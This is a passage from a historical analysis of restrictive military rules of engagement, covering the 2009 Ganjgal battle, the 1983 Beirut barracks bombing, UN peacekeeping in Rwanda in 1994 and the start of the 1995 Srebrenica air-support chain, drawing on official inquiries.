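Captain William Swenson, an Army trainer who fought at Ganjgal, told investigators that the directive had made leaders reluctant to approve difficult fire missions. His statements appear in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Oversight Review* (2013), which examines the handling of his Medal of Honor recommendation, not the battle. According to Swenson, the operations centre refused fire because civilians and their buildings were too close. Another officer had to ask seven times for smoke shells to hide the troops from the enemy. Without smoke or artillery, the troops could not break contact. The insurgents got round their flank, and most of the casualties came as the troops withdrew.

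The investigators concluded that the directive did not cause the lack of artillery support, although officers in the battle had believed that it did. The refusal of the helicopter is the clearest evidence for the investigators' view, because the reported reasons concerned paperwork and priorities, not civilians. The directive also does not explain the majors' absence or the lack of a relief force. Its public text gave no obvious reason to withhold smoke meant to hide troops in the open, because firing such smoke is not an attack on a residential compound.

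Swenson said that after the battle the same task force "started using fires more liberally". He said this by November 2009, while McChrystal's directive was still in force, so the officers evidently had more room under the rule than they used on 8 September. This also fits Swenson's complaint that they had been too afraid of the directive to use that room. An officer who approved a strike that killed villagers would have to answer for it, so refusing may have looked safer. The self-defence exception also depended on whether the troops had other options, which a captain in an operations centre with a bad radio link could not easily judge.

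The officers applying the rule therefore deserve most of the blame, as the investigators found, but the directive probably made it easier for them to refuse. The investigators worked for a command under McChrystal, so they were not fully independent judges of his directive.

Accounts also differ on whether planning was at fault. According to Combined Joint Task Force-82, the right people had not taken part in planning the artillery and air support. Swenson thought the plan for artillery support was sound but was carried out badly. He complained that the power to approve fire rested "at an echelon above reality" and wanted the operations centre to fire whenever the commander on the ground asked. That would have saved time at Ganjgal. However, an operations centre is supposed to know where other friendly units are, and if it fires without question, it cannot stop a shell from landing on them.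 The officers at Joyce could still refuse requests for fire, but they lacked the knowledge that would have justified refusing.

ISAF's commander issued a revised directive in August 2010. DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive* lists a new provision that barred subordinate commanders from tightening the guidance without his approval. This went further than the US standing rules, which let subordinates add restrictions if they report them. Under the text CENTCOM published, the commander approving a strike first had to determine that no civilians were present. If he could not assess the risk, he could approve the strike only under one of two secret exceptions, both concerned with the danger to ISAF and Afghan troops, which he often had to judge from a distance.

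## Restrictive rules and the Beirut barracks bombing, 1983

At Ganjgal, officers in an operations centre applied a directive more strictly than its text required. US Marines at Beirut's airport had done something similar with their self-defence rules in 1983, and for months none of their superiors noticed. On 23 October, a man drove a truck full of explosives into the building where about 350 of the Marines lived and worked, and the explosion killed 241 American military personnel.

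The DOD Commission (1983), which conducted the Pentagon's inquiry, is usually called the Long Commission after its chairman, the retired admiral Robert Long. It interviewed more than 125 witnesses and reported within two months. It faulted the rules of engagement, but also the mission, the intelligence and every level of command from the battalion up to the US headquarters for Europe.

### A mission called "presence"

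The Marines landed on 29 September 1982, after a Christian militia had massacred hundreds of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. They joined French and Italian troops in a multinational force, and British troops arrived later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had set out the American mission in an alert order on 23 September. The Marines were to "establish an environment" in which the Lebanese army could do its job around Beirut. They would occupy positions along a line from the airport to the presidential palace as part of a "multinational force presence".

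The drafters chose some of this wording to limit what the Marines might have to do. European Command, the US headquarters in Stuttgart that ran the operation, proposed that the Marines "occupy and secure positions along" the line, so that nobody would think they were responsible for securing an area. Its plan was for them to "deny passage" to hostile armed groups, but on 25 September the Joint Chiefs changed this to helping the Lebanese army "deter" such passage. The Marines were not to engage in combat, and had to be ready to leave if hostile action required it.

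The mission resembled the Israeli orders of 2006 in describing an effect without saying what would count as achieving it. It went down through European Command, a naval headquarters in London, the Sixth Fleet and an amphibious task force offshore, and these added little explanation. The commission found that people at different levels understood it differently:

- The Marine commanders ashore thought they had to be visible without seeming to threaten anyone, and weighed most decisions about their troops against this. Colonel Timothy Geraghty, who took command at the end of May 1983, saw the job as more diplomatic than military.
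- Every military headquarters understood that guarding the airport was not part of the mission. But the Marine commanders all believed they had some duty to keep it open, and the US ambassador valued a working airport as a symbol of Lebanese sovereignty.
- President Reagan said on television, four days after the bombing, that guarding the airport was "part of their task".

Keeping the airport open meant that about 3,000 vehicles a day drove in and out of the area around the Marines' compound. According to Time's *The Marines draw heavy fire for laxity in the Beirut bombing*, a House subcommittee found that Geraghty assumed the presence mission required a high profile, so he could not put his men behind earth walls or anti-tank trenches. Philip Habib, the envoy who had negotiated the force's entry into Lebanon, testified that better defences would not have harmed the diplomatic mission. If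 someone had asked Habib about this directly before the attack, Geraghty might have been able to build the trenches.

### Four conditions for the force's safety

The commission identified four conditions on which the Marines' safety had depended from the start. Events had undermined all of them by the autumn of 1983.

- **A fairly peaceful environment.** Most Lebanese welcomed the Marines at first. But on 18 April 1983 a van bomb wrecked the US embassy and killed more than 60 people, and in July militia shells began to hit the airport.
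- **Protection by the Lebanese army.** By late summer that army was fighting Druze and Shiite militias, and there were Beirut suburbs it did not dare enter.
- **A short stay.** Planners expected about 60 days, but the Marines had been there for almost 13 months when the truck came.
- **Evacuation if attacked.** Militias attacked, and the Marines stayed. European Command recommended on 18 October that Washington consider withdrawing them, five days before the bombing.

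The mission also depended on the Lebanese factions seeing the Marines as neutral. On 19 September US warships fired 360 shells to help the Lebanese army hold Suq al-Gharb, on high ground overlooking the airport. The Marine Corps' official history, *U.S. Marines in Lebanon, 1982-1984*, quotes Geraghty's view that this moved his men off a "razor edge line of neutrality". Officials in Washington justified the shelling as self-defence, because hostile forces on the ridge would have endangered the Marines below. European Command told its subordinates that the decision changed neither the mission nor the ROE. Washington thus treated a naval bombardment in support of another country's army as self-defence, while some sentries at the airport were standing guard with unloaded rifles.

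### The Blue Card and the White Card

The original ROE, which European Command issued on 24 September 1982, allowed force only to defend the Marines or friendly troops operating with them. Commanders had to consult higher headquarters before using force if there was time. If intruders refused to leave, the Marines were to report them and wait for guidance. The rules defined a hostile act as an attack by "releasing, launching, or firing" a weapon. They also allowed force against a "hostile threat", without defining the term.

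After the embassy bombing, Marines guarded the buildings the diplomats had moved into. On 1 May 1983 their commander at the time, Colonel James Mead, asked for rules for dealing with bombers who approached those buildings by vehicle or on foot. European Command granted his request on 7 May. The embassy guards carried the new rules on a Blue Card, and all the other Marines received a White Card.

| | Blue Card (embassy buildings) | White Card (airport and elsewhere) |
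|---|---|---|
| Magazine | In the weapon | In the weapon |
| Chamber | Empty until the Marine intends to fire | Empty unless an officer orders otherwise or the Marine must act in immediate self-defence |
| Vehicle that crosses a barrier | A hostile act: fire to disable it, then at the occupants if it does not stop | Not mentioned |
| Person who crosses a barrier | A hostile act if the person ignores warnings in Arabic and French | Not mentioned |
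| Local forces | Not mentioned | Call them to assist in all self-defence efforts |

Both cards required Marines to keep the chamber empty. The important difference was that only the Blue Card described what a car bomber does before the bomb goes off. A Marine with a White Card had to work out for himself that a driver who had not fired a shot might be attacking him.

The U.S. Marine Corps history describes an early test of the embassy rules. At 02:00 on 28 April two men tried to drive through a checkpoint at the British embassy, where some of the American diplomats were working. The Marines fired three warning shots, then three more that forced the car off the road. Lebanese troops arrested the men, who seemed drunk. One was a Syrian with false papers. The incident happened before Mead reportedly requested the rules, so he may already have changed them on his own authority, or one of the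 dates may be wrong.

Some sentries at the airport had less freedom than the White Card gave them. Geraghty ordered those on the inner posts of the compound to keep magazines out of their rifles because he worried that an accidental shot might hit a civilian. Every Marine the commission interviewed was unhappy with the restriction. Geraghty was entitled to tighten the rules, but his order contradicted the card the sentries carried.

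Veterans interviewed for the American Legion's *They Came in Peace* remember having to radio for permission to return fire. One recalled that his unit "started to make sure our radios didn't work", so that the senior Marine present could decide. The rules let a commander act without permission when there was no time to ask for it, and these Marines deliberately created a similar exception. The ROE still allowed the force to fight back against ordinary attacks. A statement of 30 August from the Reagan Library (1983) describes Marines answering mortar, rocket and small-arms fire with artillery, small arms and a rocket from a helicopter, as their rules provided for.

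### How the same rules came to mean two things

Late on 23 October, after the bombing, the task force offshore asked to change the ROE so that the Marines at the airport could fire on any civilian vehicle that approached their positions at high speed and ignored signals to stop. (The commission's report elsewhere attributes the request to the Marines ashore, on 24 October.) European Command answered on 25 October that the self-protection rules already gave the Marines this authority, and that the embassy guards had needed extra rules in May only because protecting diplomats went beyond self-defense. The naval headquarters in London approved the change the next day anyway.

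A month later, the Sixth Fleet proposed a rule allowing prompt, forceful action against anyone who tried to break into an area the Marines occupied. European Command and the London headquarters again replied that the authority already existed, but this time European Command agreed to write it down.

Both readings were reasonable. Officers in Stuttgart reasoned that a truck speeding towards a barracks threatens the people inside, so the right of self-defence allowed the Marines to shoot at it without headquarters having to list every kind of threat. The Marines started from the definition of a hostile act, which referred to firing weapons. Headquarters had just added vehicles to that definition, but only for the embassy. When one group is given a permission, people tend to conclude that the group needed it and that everyone else still lacks it. The cards strengthened this impression, since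 a Marine who moved from the embassy to the airport exchanged a card that covered vehicles for one that did not. Marines who had served in both places told the commission that the two cards made the danger at the airport seem smaller.

The disagreement went unnoticed for more than five months because it had no visible effect. The commission records no earlier attempt to drive a vehicle into the compound, so sentries had no reason to shoot at one, whether or not they thought they were allowed to. Mead, who had made the request in May, left Beirut at the end of that month, and Geraghty inherited the cards. Geraghty believed the new rules applied only to the embassy, and European Command believed he already had what he needed, so neither had a reason to raise the matter.

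Inspections might have exposed the problem, but senior officers thought it improper to tell the commander on the spot how to protect his force. Many visited, and none recommended better security. Somebody could also have asked, as in Shattuck's exercise, whether a sentry at the airport was allowed to shoot at a truck that drove through the wire. Requesting authority in May would have helped even though the request was unnecessary, because the Marines would have learned from the reply that they already had it.

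The commission agreed with the Marines on this point, judging that after April the rules at the airport were "neither effective nor adequate" and that European Command should have extended the embassy rules to the whole force. This seems right, because a lance corporal at a guard post has only a few seconds to decide whether to fire on a truck. He needs somebody to have already worked out that a general right of self-defence allows it, whereas a colonel with a staff and a legal adviser may be able to deduce that himself.

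### The attack

At about 05:00 on Sunday 23 October, the sentry on Post 6 saw a yellow Mercedes truck circle the public car park south of the headquarters building and drive away. He did not report it, because it had not stopped. At 06:22 a similar truck sped along the edge of the compound, turned sharply and ran over the barbed wire. It passed between Posts 6 and 7, went through an open gate and drove around some sewer pipes that served as barriers. It then flattened the guard sergeant's booth and stopped in the lobby, where it exploded a second or two later.

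Several Marines understood at once what they were seeing. The sentry on Post 7 put a magazine into his rifle, chambered a round and took aim, but by then the truck was inside. Witnesses estimated its speed at more than 35 miles an hour. At 35 miles an hour, a truck covers the roughly 330 feet from the road to the building in about six and a half seconds.

The bomb had the force of more than 12,000 pounds of TNT. It went off inside the building, beneath a tall covered courtyard, and the walls confined the blast and multiplied its effect. The blast lifted the building off its columns, and it collapsed on the people inside, most of whom were asleep.

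### Other causes

The commission put much of the blame on the decision to house about a quarter of the battalion in one building. It held the battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Howard Gerlach, responsible for this, and Geraghty for allowing it. The two officers wanted to protect their men from artillery, which had been the main danger so far. The building was made of steel and reinforced concrete, and nobody had been killed or wounded inside it, although militias had shelled the area for months. It also had the best view and radio reception in the Marines' area. But housing so many men there made a car bomb far more deadly.

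After the embassy bombing, European Command sent its anti-terrorism specialist to Beirut to review the security of the office that handled military aid to Lebanon. He concluded that a more spectacular attack would follow and that US military forces were the "most defined and logical target". He began moving the aid office's staff out of shared buildings, so that no single bomb could kill many of them, and told the Marine commander, Geraghty, about the plan. He did not examine the Marines' security, because his orders did not cover it and he thought it improper to ask an operational commander for permission to inspect. European Command, which had delegated the Marines' protection to Geraghty, therefore had a specialist in the city who expected another attack, but did not use him to check Geraghty's security measures.

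Gerlach had also relaxed the guard. In daylight, one sentry manned each of Posts 4 to 7, and Post 8 was empty on the morning of the attack. None of the posts had an anti-tank weapon. The guards' instructions explained how to search vehicles at the gates but did not cover a vehicle that broke through the perimeter. The arrangements that morning fell short of the Marines' written orders for the two middle levels of alert. The commission could not tell whether following the orders would have prevented the disaster, but would not rule it out.

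Intelligence agencies had sent more than 100 warnings of car bombs since May. None gave the time, place or method of this attack, and the threats seldom materialised, so Geraghty had little reason to treat one day differently from another. He never received a useful FBI finding that the embassy bombers had used bottled gas to make their explosives far more powerful, because it circulated only within the FBI, the CIA and the State Department.

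General Paul Kelley, the head of the Marine Corps, told Congress that security had been adequate for anything a prudent commander should have expected. According to the U.S. Marine Corps history, he called the attack a "flying truck bomb" and said the April embassy bombing was too different to have served as a warning. He had a point about the size of the bomb, which FBI experts put at perhaps six to nine times that of the embassy bomb. His argument is much weaker on the method, because Marines at the embassy buildings had carried a card since the spring with instructions for what to do if a vehicle drove through a barricade.

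### Whether different rules could have stopped the truck

If the sentries had carried Blue Cards and obeyed them, the man on Post 7 would have had a magazine in his rifle and known immediately that he could fire as soon as the truck crossed the wire. He might have fired several shots. Rifle bullets are unlikely to stop a heavy truck within a few seconds, though a lucky one could have killed the driver or made him swerve. Rules could not have closed the gate or given the sentry a weapon that would reliably stop the truck.

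The commission thought the bomb would probably have caused major damage and significant casualties even if it had gone off in the road, 330 feet away, though it did not say how many. Stopping the truck at the perimeter would almost certainly have lowered the death toll, because so much of the damage came from the bomb exploding inside the building. Better rules would have given some chance of a smaller disaster, but a closed gate, a trench and fewer people in the building would probably have reduced the harm more. All of these depended on how Geraghty and Gerlach understood the mission and the threat.

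Another suicide bomber destroyed a French barracks in Beirut within about a minute of the explosion at the airport, killing 58, according to *The Making of a Tragedy* (2023). The French did not carry the American cards, so such an attack could evidently succeed without them. Drawing much more from the comparison would require knowing what the French sentries were allowed to do and whether they fired. On 4 November a bomber in a small truck attacked the Israeli military headquarters in Tyre, in southern Lebanon, killing 46 people. The commission cited this attack, on an army with excellent intelligence and long experience of terrorism, as evidence that people put too much faith in physical defences.

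Looser rules would also have carried a risk at a busy civilian airport, though how much depended on the wording. The Blue Card let Marines shoot at a vehicle once it crossed a barricade, which few innocent drivers do and any sentry can see. The request of 23 October would have let them shoot at a vehicle that approached fast and ignored signals. That would have given a sentry more time, but it would also have allowed him to shoot at someone rushing to catch a flight who had not noticed him. The US Navy faced a similar choice when it loosened its rules for ships in the Persian Gulf a few years later.

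## UN peacekeepers refused wider authority in Rwanda, 1994

The Marines at Beirut's airport had more authority than they realised, and nobody asked about it until after the bombing. In early 1994, Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, repeatedly asked for permission to seize illegal weapons, but UN headquarters in New York either refused or allowed him less than he wanted. In April, extremists from the Hutu majority began killing the Tutsi minority and moderate Hutu. They killed about 800,000 people in roughly 100 days.

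In 1999 an independent United Nations inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden, examined what had gone wrong. The UN filed the inquiry's report under the title *Letter dated 15 December 1999 from the Secretary-General* (1999). Kofi Annan, the secretary-general who appointed the inquiry, had been the head of UN peacekeeping in 1994. The inquiry severely criticised his old department but agreed with it on whether Dallaire could raid arms caches.

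### A mandate without weapons searches

Rwanda's government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a Tutsi-led rebel army, signed a peace agreement in Arusha, Tanzania, in August 1993. Both sides wanted a neutral force to guarantee security across the country, find arms caches and help recover weapons from civilians. Dallaire led a reconnaissance mission and estimated that this would take 4,500 troops. Officials in New York doubted that the Security Council would agree, because the United States had suggested a symbolic presence of 100. The secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, asked for 2,548 troops.

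The Security Council set up the force, UNAMIR, in resolution 872 of 5 October 1993, but dropped a proposal that the force should help recover arms. UNAMIR was to "contribute to the security of the city of Kigali", the capital, within a weapons-secure area "established by the parties". It was also to monitor the ceasefire and investigate breaches of the agreement on merging the two armies.

The Security Council deliberately left UNAMIR's authority to use force vague. Colin Keating, New Zealand's ambassador at the time, recalled asking whether the mission could use force if threats emerged in Kigali. He was speaking at a 2014 conference recorded in the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Inside the UN Security Council, April – July 1994*. He remembered the British ambassador, David Hannay, replying that this was a matter for the rules of engagement (ROE). Hannay did not recall the remark but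 agreed that the Council never negotiates ROE. American diplomats offered clearer wording, but returned the next morning with instructions to oppose it. The US government thought the wording would turn UNAMIR from a Chapter VI operation, which keeps a peace with the parties' consent, into a Chapter VII one, which can enforce it. Keating believed the United States would have vetoed such a change.

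### Rules that nobody approved

The Security Council left the use of force to the rules of engagement. Dallaire's assistant, Brent Beardsley, says in the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Major Brent Beardsley* that UN headquarters in New York told the mission to write its own rules, although he thought this was a job for politicians and lawyers. Dallaire sent a draft on 23 November 1993.

Human Rights Watch's *Ignoring Genocide* quotes the main provisions. Peacekeepers could fire to defend themselves, other UN personnel and people under their protection, and "when other lives are in mortal danger". Paragraph 17 went further, warning of ethnically or politically motivated crimes, such as executions and attacks on refugees, that would "morally and legally require UNAMIR to use all available means to halt them". Beardsley says the drafters had in mind recent massacres in Rwanda and pictures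 of prisoners behind barbed wire in Bosnia.

Headquarters never formally approved or rejected the draft. According to Beardsley, Dallaire asked about it roughly once a month, and it was still marked "interim" when the genocide began. Maurice Baril, the secretary-general's military adviser, told the inquiry he thought the draft was good, but that headquarters treated such rules as guidelines and had no procedure for approving them. The inquiry considered it reasonable for Dallaire to take headquarters' silence as approval. Another senior UNAMIR commander said that the rules did not match reality and that he ignored them.

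UN operations usually have a restrictive default, so UNAMIR's officers could not be sure that paragraph 17 of the unapproved draft rules allowed them anything. A plain refusal would at least have made the limits of Dallaire's authority clear to him. In April 1994, Keating was arguing in the Council that Dallaire could use force to protect civilians, without knowing that the draft existed.

### The cable of 11 January

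On 10 January 1994 UNAMIR officers met a man who called himself Jean-Pierre. He said he was a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, the militia of President Juvénal Habyarimana's party. That night Dallaire (1994), in *Request for Protection of Informant*, a cable to Baril dated 11 January, passed on what the man had told them:

- The Interahamwe had trained 1,700 men in army camps and spread them around Kigali in groups of 40.
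- He had orders to register all the Tutsi in the city and suspected that it was for their extermination. His men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes.
- The militia planned to provoke Belgian peacekeepers and kill some of them, so that Belgium would withdraw its troops.
- He could show UNAMIR a cache of at least 135 weapons if it protected him and his family.

Dallaire wrote that it was "our intention to take action within the next 36 hours". He asked for guidance on protecting the informant, but not for permission to raid the cache. He announced his plan and left it to his superiors to object, as the US Army advises its officers to do.

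UN headquarters in New York objected that same evening and, in a cable in Annan's name, told UNAMIR to take no action, not even reconnaissance, until it had clear guidance. Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, the secretary-general's representative in Rwanda, replied that a leading opposition politician had total confidence in the informant, and that Dallaire would call off the raid if it looked too risky. Headquarters then ruled that the raid clearly exceeded the mandate. It added that the "overriding consideration" was to avoid anything that might lead to the use of force and "unanticipated repercussions".

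Annan's deputy, Iqbal Riza, took responsibility for these replies in a Frontline interview (*Iqbal Riza*) and summed up the reaction as "Not Somalia, again." Three months before the replies, 18 American soldiers had died in Somalia, and 24 Pakistani peacekeepers had died there a few months before that. According to *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* (Dobbs, 2014), a UN spokesman later explained that officials felt they had to keep Dallaire "on a leash".

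UN headquarters also doubted the informant, with some reason. Dobbs identifies him as Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, whose bosses suspected him of selling the militia's weapons for his own profit. Judges at the international tribunal for Rwanda later found that he had lied about his commando training. They accepted that the army had armed and trained the militia, but not that he had proved the purpose was to exterminate Tutsi. UN headquarters had forbidden reconnaissance, the quickest way to test his story. Even so, on 12 January Turatsinze took a Senegalese peacekeeper into the ruling party's headquarters and showed him about 50 automatic rifles, and the next evening he showed UNAMIR three more sites.

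New York instructed Dallaire and Booh-Booh to take the information to Habyarimana and to assume that he knew nothing, although Dallaire had complained to him about arms distribution a week earlier. They gave him 48 hours to report what he had done about it. Habyarimana promised to investigate and never reported back. Booh-Booh heard that the party's president had responded by ordering his people to hand out weapons faster. Belgium, France and the United States would not give the informant asylum, and he disappeared in February.

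### Later requests and the dispute over authority

Dallaire and Booh-Booh kept asking. The UN inquiry, Dobbs and a chronology by Human Rights Watch record the main exchanges.

| Date | Request | Answer from New York |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | A broader interpretation of the mandate | No direct answer on record |
| 31 January–3 February | Authority for operations against confirmed arms caches and people known to hold illegal weapons | UNAMIR may monitor, and may help the Rwandan authorities recover weapons, but may not act alone |
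| 15 February | Searches supported by the Rwandan gendarmerie and army, with details sent to New York first | Headquarters questions the idea, asks for clarification and says public security is the authorities' job |
| 27 February | Approval of a plan to confiscate weapons, and 150 more soldiers | Weapons are for self-defence only; concentrate on getting the new government installed |

The permission to help the Rwandan authorities was of little use. Dallaire pointed out that neither the gendarmerie nor the army had the resources for such searches, and Belgium's ambassador in Kigali reported that many of the police were apparently involved with the militia. By the end of January, after more than 1,200 patrols and 306 checkpoints, UNAMIR had collected nine weapons.

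Dallaire thought he already had the authority he needed, and cited the clause in the Arusha agreement about recovering weapons from civilians. The Belgian ambassador also thought the rules allowed seizures, but noted that Dallaire would not act without New York's explicit approval. Belgian peacekeepers had set a precedent on 3 January by seizing a hidden stock of arms, though they later returned it to the Rwandan army, which was said to own it.

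Baril, Annan and Riza all held that a raid would exceed the mandate, and the inquiry saw no reason to criticise them for this. They had the better reading of the resolution. The parties at Arusha could request tasks for UNAMIR, but only the Council could assign them, and it had considered weapons recovery and left it out. Their position was weaker by February, when the government was asking for help. An index of the cables at the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum lists a request from the defence minister on 3 February. Riza's objection to the searches Dallaire then proposed was practical. He did not want a force of about 1,500 to take on a job that an army of more than 30,000 said it could not do.

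Dallaire had a much stronger case for using force to save someone's life than for searching for guns. His draft rules allowed such force, and nobody had objected to them. But UN headquarters in New York had discouraged the use of force in every answer since January, and in late March the commander in Kigali, Colonel Luc Marchal, again told his men to negotiate and avoid shooting.

### 7 April

At about 20:30 on 6 April, somebody shot down Habyarimana's plane as it came in to land at Kigali. Within an hour the Presidential Guard was setting up roadblocks, and by morning soldiers were hunting down politicians who supported the peace agreement.

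The prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, fled over a wall into a UN compound. Dallaire says he telephoned Riza at 09:20 to say that he might have to use force to save her, and that Riza told him UNAMIR was not to fire until fired upon. Rwandan soldiers found her soon after 10:00 and shot her. Riza's later comments conflict with the instruction Dallaire reported. He said that troops "did not need instructions from New York" to shoot when lives were in danger, and that nobody would have blamed them even if this was not strictly within the mandate.

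The Belgians asked for a broader interpretation of the rules of engagement. Headquarters answered that no change was necessary because Dallaire could interpret the rules as the situation required, much as European Command had told the Marines after the Beirut bombing. UNAMIR's officers took this to confirm the restrictive rules they had followed since January. On 9 April New York let Dallaire exceed his mandate where this was essential to evacuate foreigners, but he still could not join in combat except in self-defence.

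The Belgian soldiers guarding the prime minister's house had a right to defend themselves under any version of the rules. About 20 Rwandan soldiers with guns and grenades surrounded them and demanded their weapons. Their battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Dewez, told them by radio to keep their weapons and negotiate. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Lotin, replied at 08:49 that four of his men had already been disarmed, and Dewez authorised him to surrender the remaining weapons if he thought it necessary. The Rwandans drove the Belgians to an army camp, where soldiers beat and killed all ten. Some Belgian soldiers believed they could legitimately fire in virtually no circumstances, and some of them blamed this belief for the capture, though Lotin's group was also badly outnumbered.

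Elsewhere in the city, Ghanaian guards left the home of a minister, Landoald Ndasingwa, before soldiers arrived and murdered him and his family. The inquiry found that the rules of engagement would have allowed peacekeepers to resist such attacks. The one time Belgian troops opened fire on a mixed crowd of soldiers and militia, outside the Amahoro stadium that afternoon, they killed 15 people. The rest fled and caused no more trouble in the area for a day.

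### The withdrawal and the troops who stayed

Belgium decided on 10 April to withdraw its troops, which Turatsinze had said was the militia's aim, and then lobbied for the whole force to leave. The next day 90 Belgian peacekeepers left a technical school where about 2,000 people had taken refuge, because their commanders wanted them to evacuate foreigners. Their lieutenant, Luc Lemaire, let the refugees think it was a routine exercise. Militiamen and soldiers killed most of the refugees that afternoon. Lemaire later testified that he had too few men and too little ammunition to escort them all to safety.

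Nigeria proposed strengthening UNAMIR, while the United States at first wanted to withdraw it entirely. On 21 April the Security Council voted unanimously, in resolution 912, to cut the force to about 270. Nigeria's ambassador, Ibrahim Gambari, told Frontline that he had known in his heart that the vote was wrong, and blamed the pressure for consensus.

Dallaire kept about 540 troops because he never found the right moment to fly out the surplus. UNAMIR protected more than 15,000 people at the Amahoro stadium and another 5,000 to 6,000 at the King Faisal Hospital. Between 27 May and 20 June it moved 3,904 displaced people during the fighting in Kigali. A Senegalese captain, Mbaye Diagne, saved at least a hundred people by himself, according to BBC reporter Mark Doyle in an interview with *Frontline*.

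UN headquarters in New York had not ordered Dallaire to shelter anyone. He decided that his mandate and draft rules justified it, and let his subordinates take people in. One person connected with the mission told Human Rights Watch that to do any good "you just had to do it and not ask New York". Such initiative had limits. The government's forces mostly left the remaining peacekeepers alone, because the UN's presence gave the regime some legitimacy and did not interfere with the killing elsewhere. The peacekeepers could not always protect people on the move, and attackers struck an evacuation convoy on 3 May.

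### Rules, troops and political will

In 1997 a Belgian parliamentary commission was weighing evidence that the peacekeepers could have prevented or hindered the genocide if their superiors had not thwarted them (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. Could Have Hindered Rwanda Killing, Panel Says*). Dallaire similarly told the tribunal that he had "clear orders" not to carry out deterrent operations (Washington Times, 2004).

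The January raid would probably not have stopped the genocide. The cache held about 135 guns, and most of the killers used machetes and clubs. A successful raid might have shown the militia that UNAMIR would fight, and the inquiry thought the refusal had shown them that it would not. But the raid might also have started the clash with Belgian troops that the militia was hoping for.

In April the force could not have done much more, even with wider authority. Daily reports published by the National Security Archive (2014) show that it was still badly equipped three months after it arrived. It had received eight of the 22 armoured vehicles it requested, and only five were roadworthy. When the killing began, most units had one or two days' drinking water and two or three days' fuel, and were short of ammunition. The largest contingent in Kigali, more than 900 Bangladeshis, had little training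 and soon stopped obeying orders. The peacekeepers at Srebrenica the following year could at least ask for NATO aircraft. *Rwanda Peacekeeping Force Commander Romeo Dallaire the living hell that surrounds us* (Unredacted, 2015) reproduces part of a later cable in which Dallaire reported that none of his armoured vehicles worked and that he had been without fuel for three days.

Better troops were close by. About 900 French and Belgian soldiers flew in to evacuate foreigners, and 300 US marines waited in neighbouring Burundi. Human Rights Watch calculates that, together with some Italians and UNAMIR's best units, these troops would have made a force of nearly 2,000 capable soldiers, about as many as the Rwandan army's effective troops in the capital. Dallaire and Marchal thought such a force could have restored order. Riza disagreed, because neighbours were killing neighbours in villages across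 the country. Human Rights Watch answers that the regime was so centralised that stopping the killing in Kigali during the first week would have stopped it elsewhere. That seems plausible for the first few days, before the killing had spread, but it was never tested.

Memories of Somalia help to explain why UN headquarters read the mandate so narrowly and why the United States wanted no part in a larger mission. In late February, Belgian diplomats learned that the United States and Britain opposed a stronger mandate, partly because of the cost. Headquarters officials therefore had good reason to expect the Council to refuse one. But the inquiry found no evidence that they told the Council the mandate was too weak to deal with the arms caches, or showed it the January cable. Dallaire had sent his requests to the correct officials, who answered them without the Council having seen them.

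The Council eventually widened the mandate. On 17 May, in resolution 918, it told UNAMIR to protect civilians at risk and authorised 5,500 troops. But UNAMIR had only 550 troops on 25 July, a week after the RPF had won the war and ended the genocide.

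## UN peacekeepers and the air support requests at Srebrenica, 1995

The Security Council had already authorised NATO aircraft to support the Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica, in eastern Bosnia, whereas Dallaire in Rwanda had asked for authority that the Council had not given him. But several headquarters had to approve each Dutch request for air support. Between 6 and 11 July 1995, as the Bosnian Serb army advanced on the town, the Dutch asked repeatedly for aircraft. NATO dropped two bombs on the afternoon of 11 July, when the Serbs were already in the town. Over the following days the Serbs killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys.

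The most detailed source on the requests is the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999). Kofi Annan, who headed UN peacekeeping in July 1995, submitted it as secretary-general and counted himself among the officials at fault. The Dutch government commissioned a separate history, *Srebrenica Reconstruction, background, consequences and analyses*, from NIOD, the country's institute for war, Holocaust and genocide studies. According to the German monthly Blätter, the history's findings prompted Wim Kok's government to resign in 2002.

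### A mandate to deter attacks

On 16 April 1993, a year into the Bosnian war, the Security Council declared Srebrenica, which Serb forces had surrounded, a "safe area" that nobody should attack. The UN Secretariat told the commander of UNPROFOR, the peacekeeping force, that the resolution did not oblige him to protect the town. On 18 April, the commanders of the Bosnian government army and the Bosnian Serb army agreed that the Bosniacs (Bosnian Muslims) in the town would hand their weapons to the peacekeepers in return for a ceasefire and a company of UN troops. The Bosniacs gave up about 300 weapons, many of them broken, and moved others out of town.

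Resolution 836, of 4 June 1993, gave UNPROFOR a mandate "to deter attacks" on the safe areas, which by then numbered six. The drafters avoided the words "protect" and "defend". They allowed force in reply to bombardments and armed incursions, but put the phrase "acting in self-defence" before that permission. Russia's ambassador said that UN forces would now stop any attack by all necessary means. The Secretariat, however, told UNPROFOR that the resolution's sponsors expected deterrence to come mainly from the force's presence rather than its strength.

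UNPROFOR's commander estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops for a force strong enough to deter attacks. The Security Council approved a "light option" of 7,600, which relied on the threat of air attack to compensate for the smaller force. None of the resolution's sponsors offered troops at first, and after almost seven months fewer than 3,000 had arrived. Francis Briquemont, the general commanding in Bosnia, complained of a "fantastic gap" between the Council's resolutions and the means to carry them out, and said he had stopped reading the resolutions.

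### The approval chain and the dual key

The UN distinguished two uses of air power. Close air support was a limited, defensive attack on forces directly attacking peacekeepers. Air strikes were offensive and could hit targets far from the fighting. In August 1993 the UN and NATO agreed that air strikes needed the consent of both UNPROFOR's force commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe, an arrangement known as the "dual key".

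By July 1995 a request for close air support from Srebrenica had to pass through four UN levels before NATO could act on it:

1. Sector North-East, a regional headquarters in Tuzla.
2. UNPROFOR's headquarters for Bosnia, in Sarajevo. Its commander, General Rupert Smith, was on leave, and his Dutch chief of staff, Cees Nicolai, handled most of the contact with Srebrenica.
3. The headquarters in Zagreb for all UN forces in the former Yugoslavia, under the French general Bernard Janvier.
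4. Yasushi Akashi, the secretary-general's special representative.

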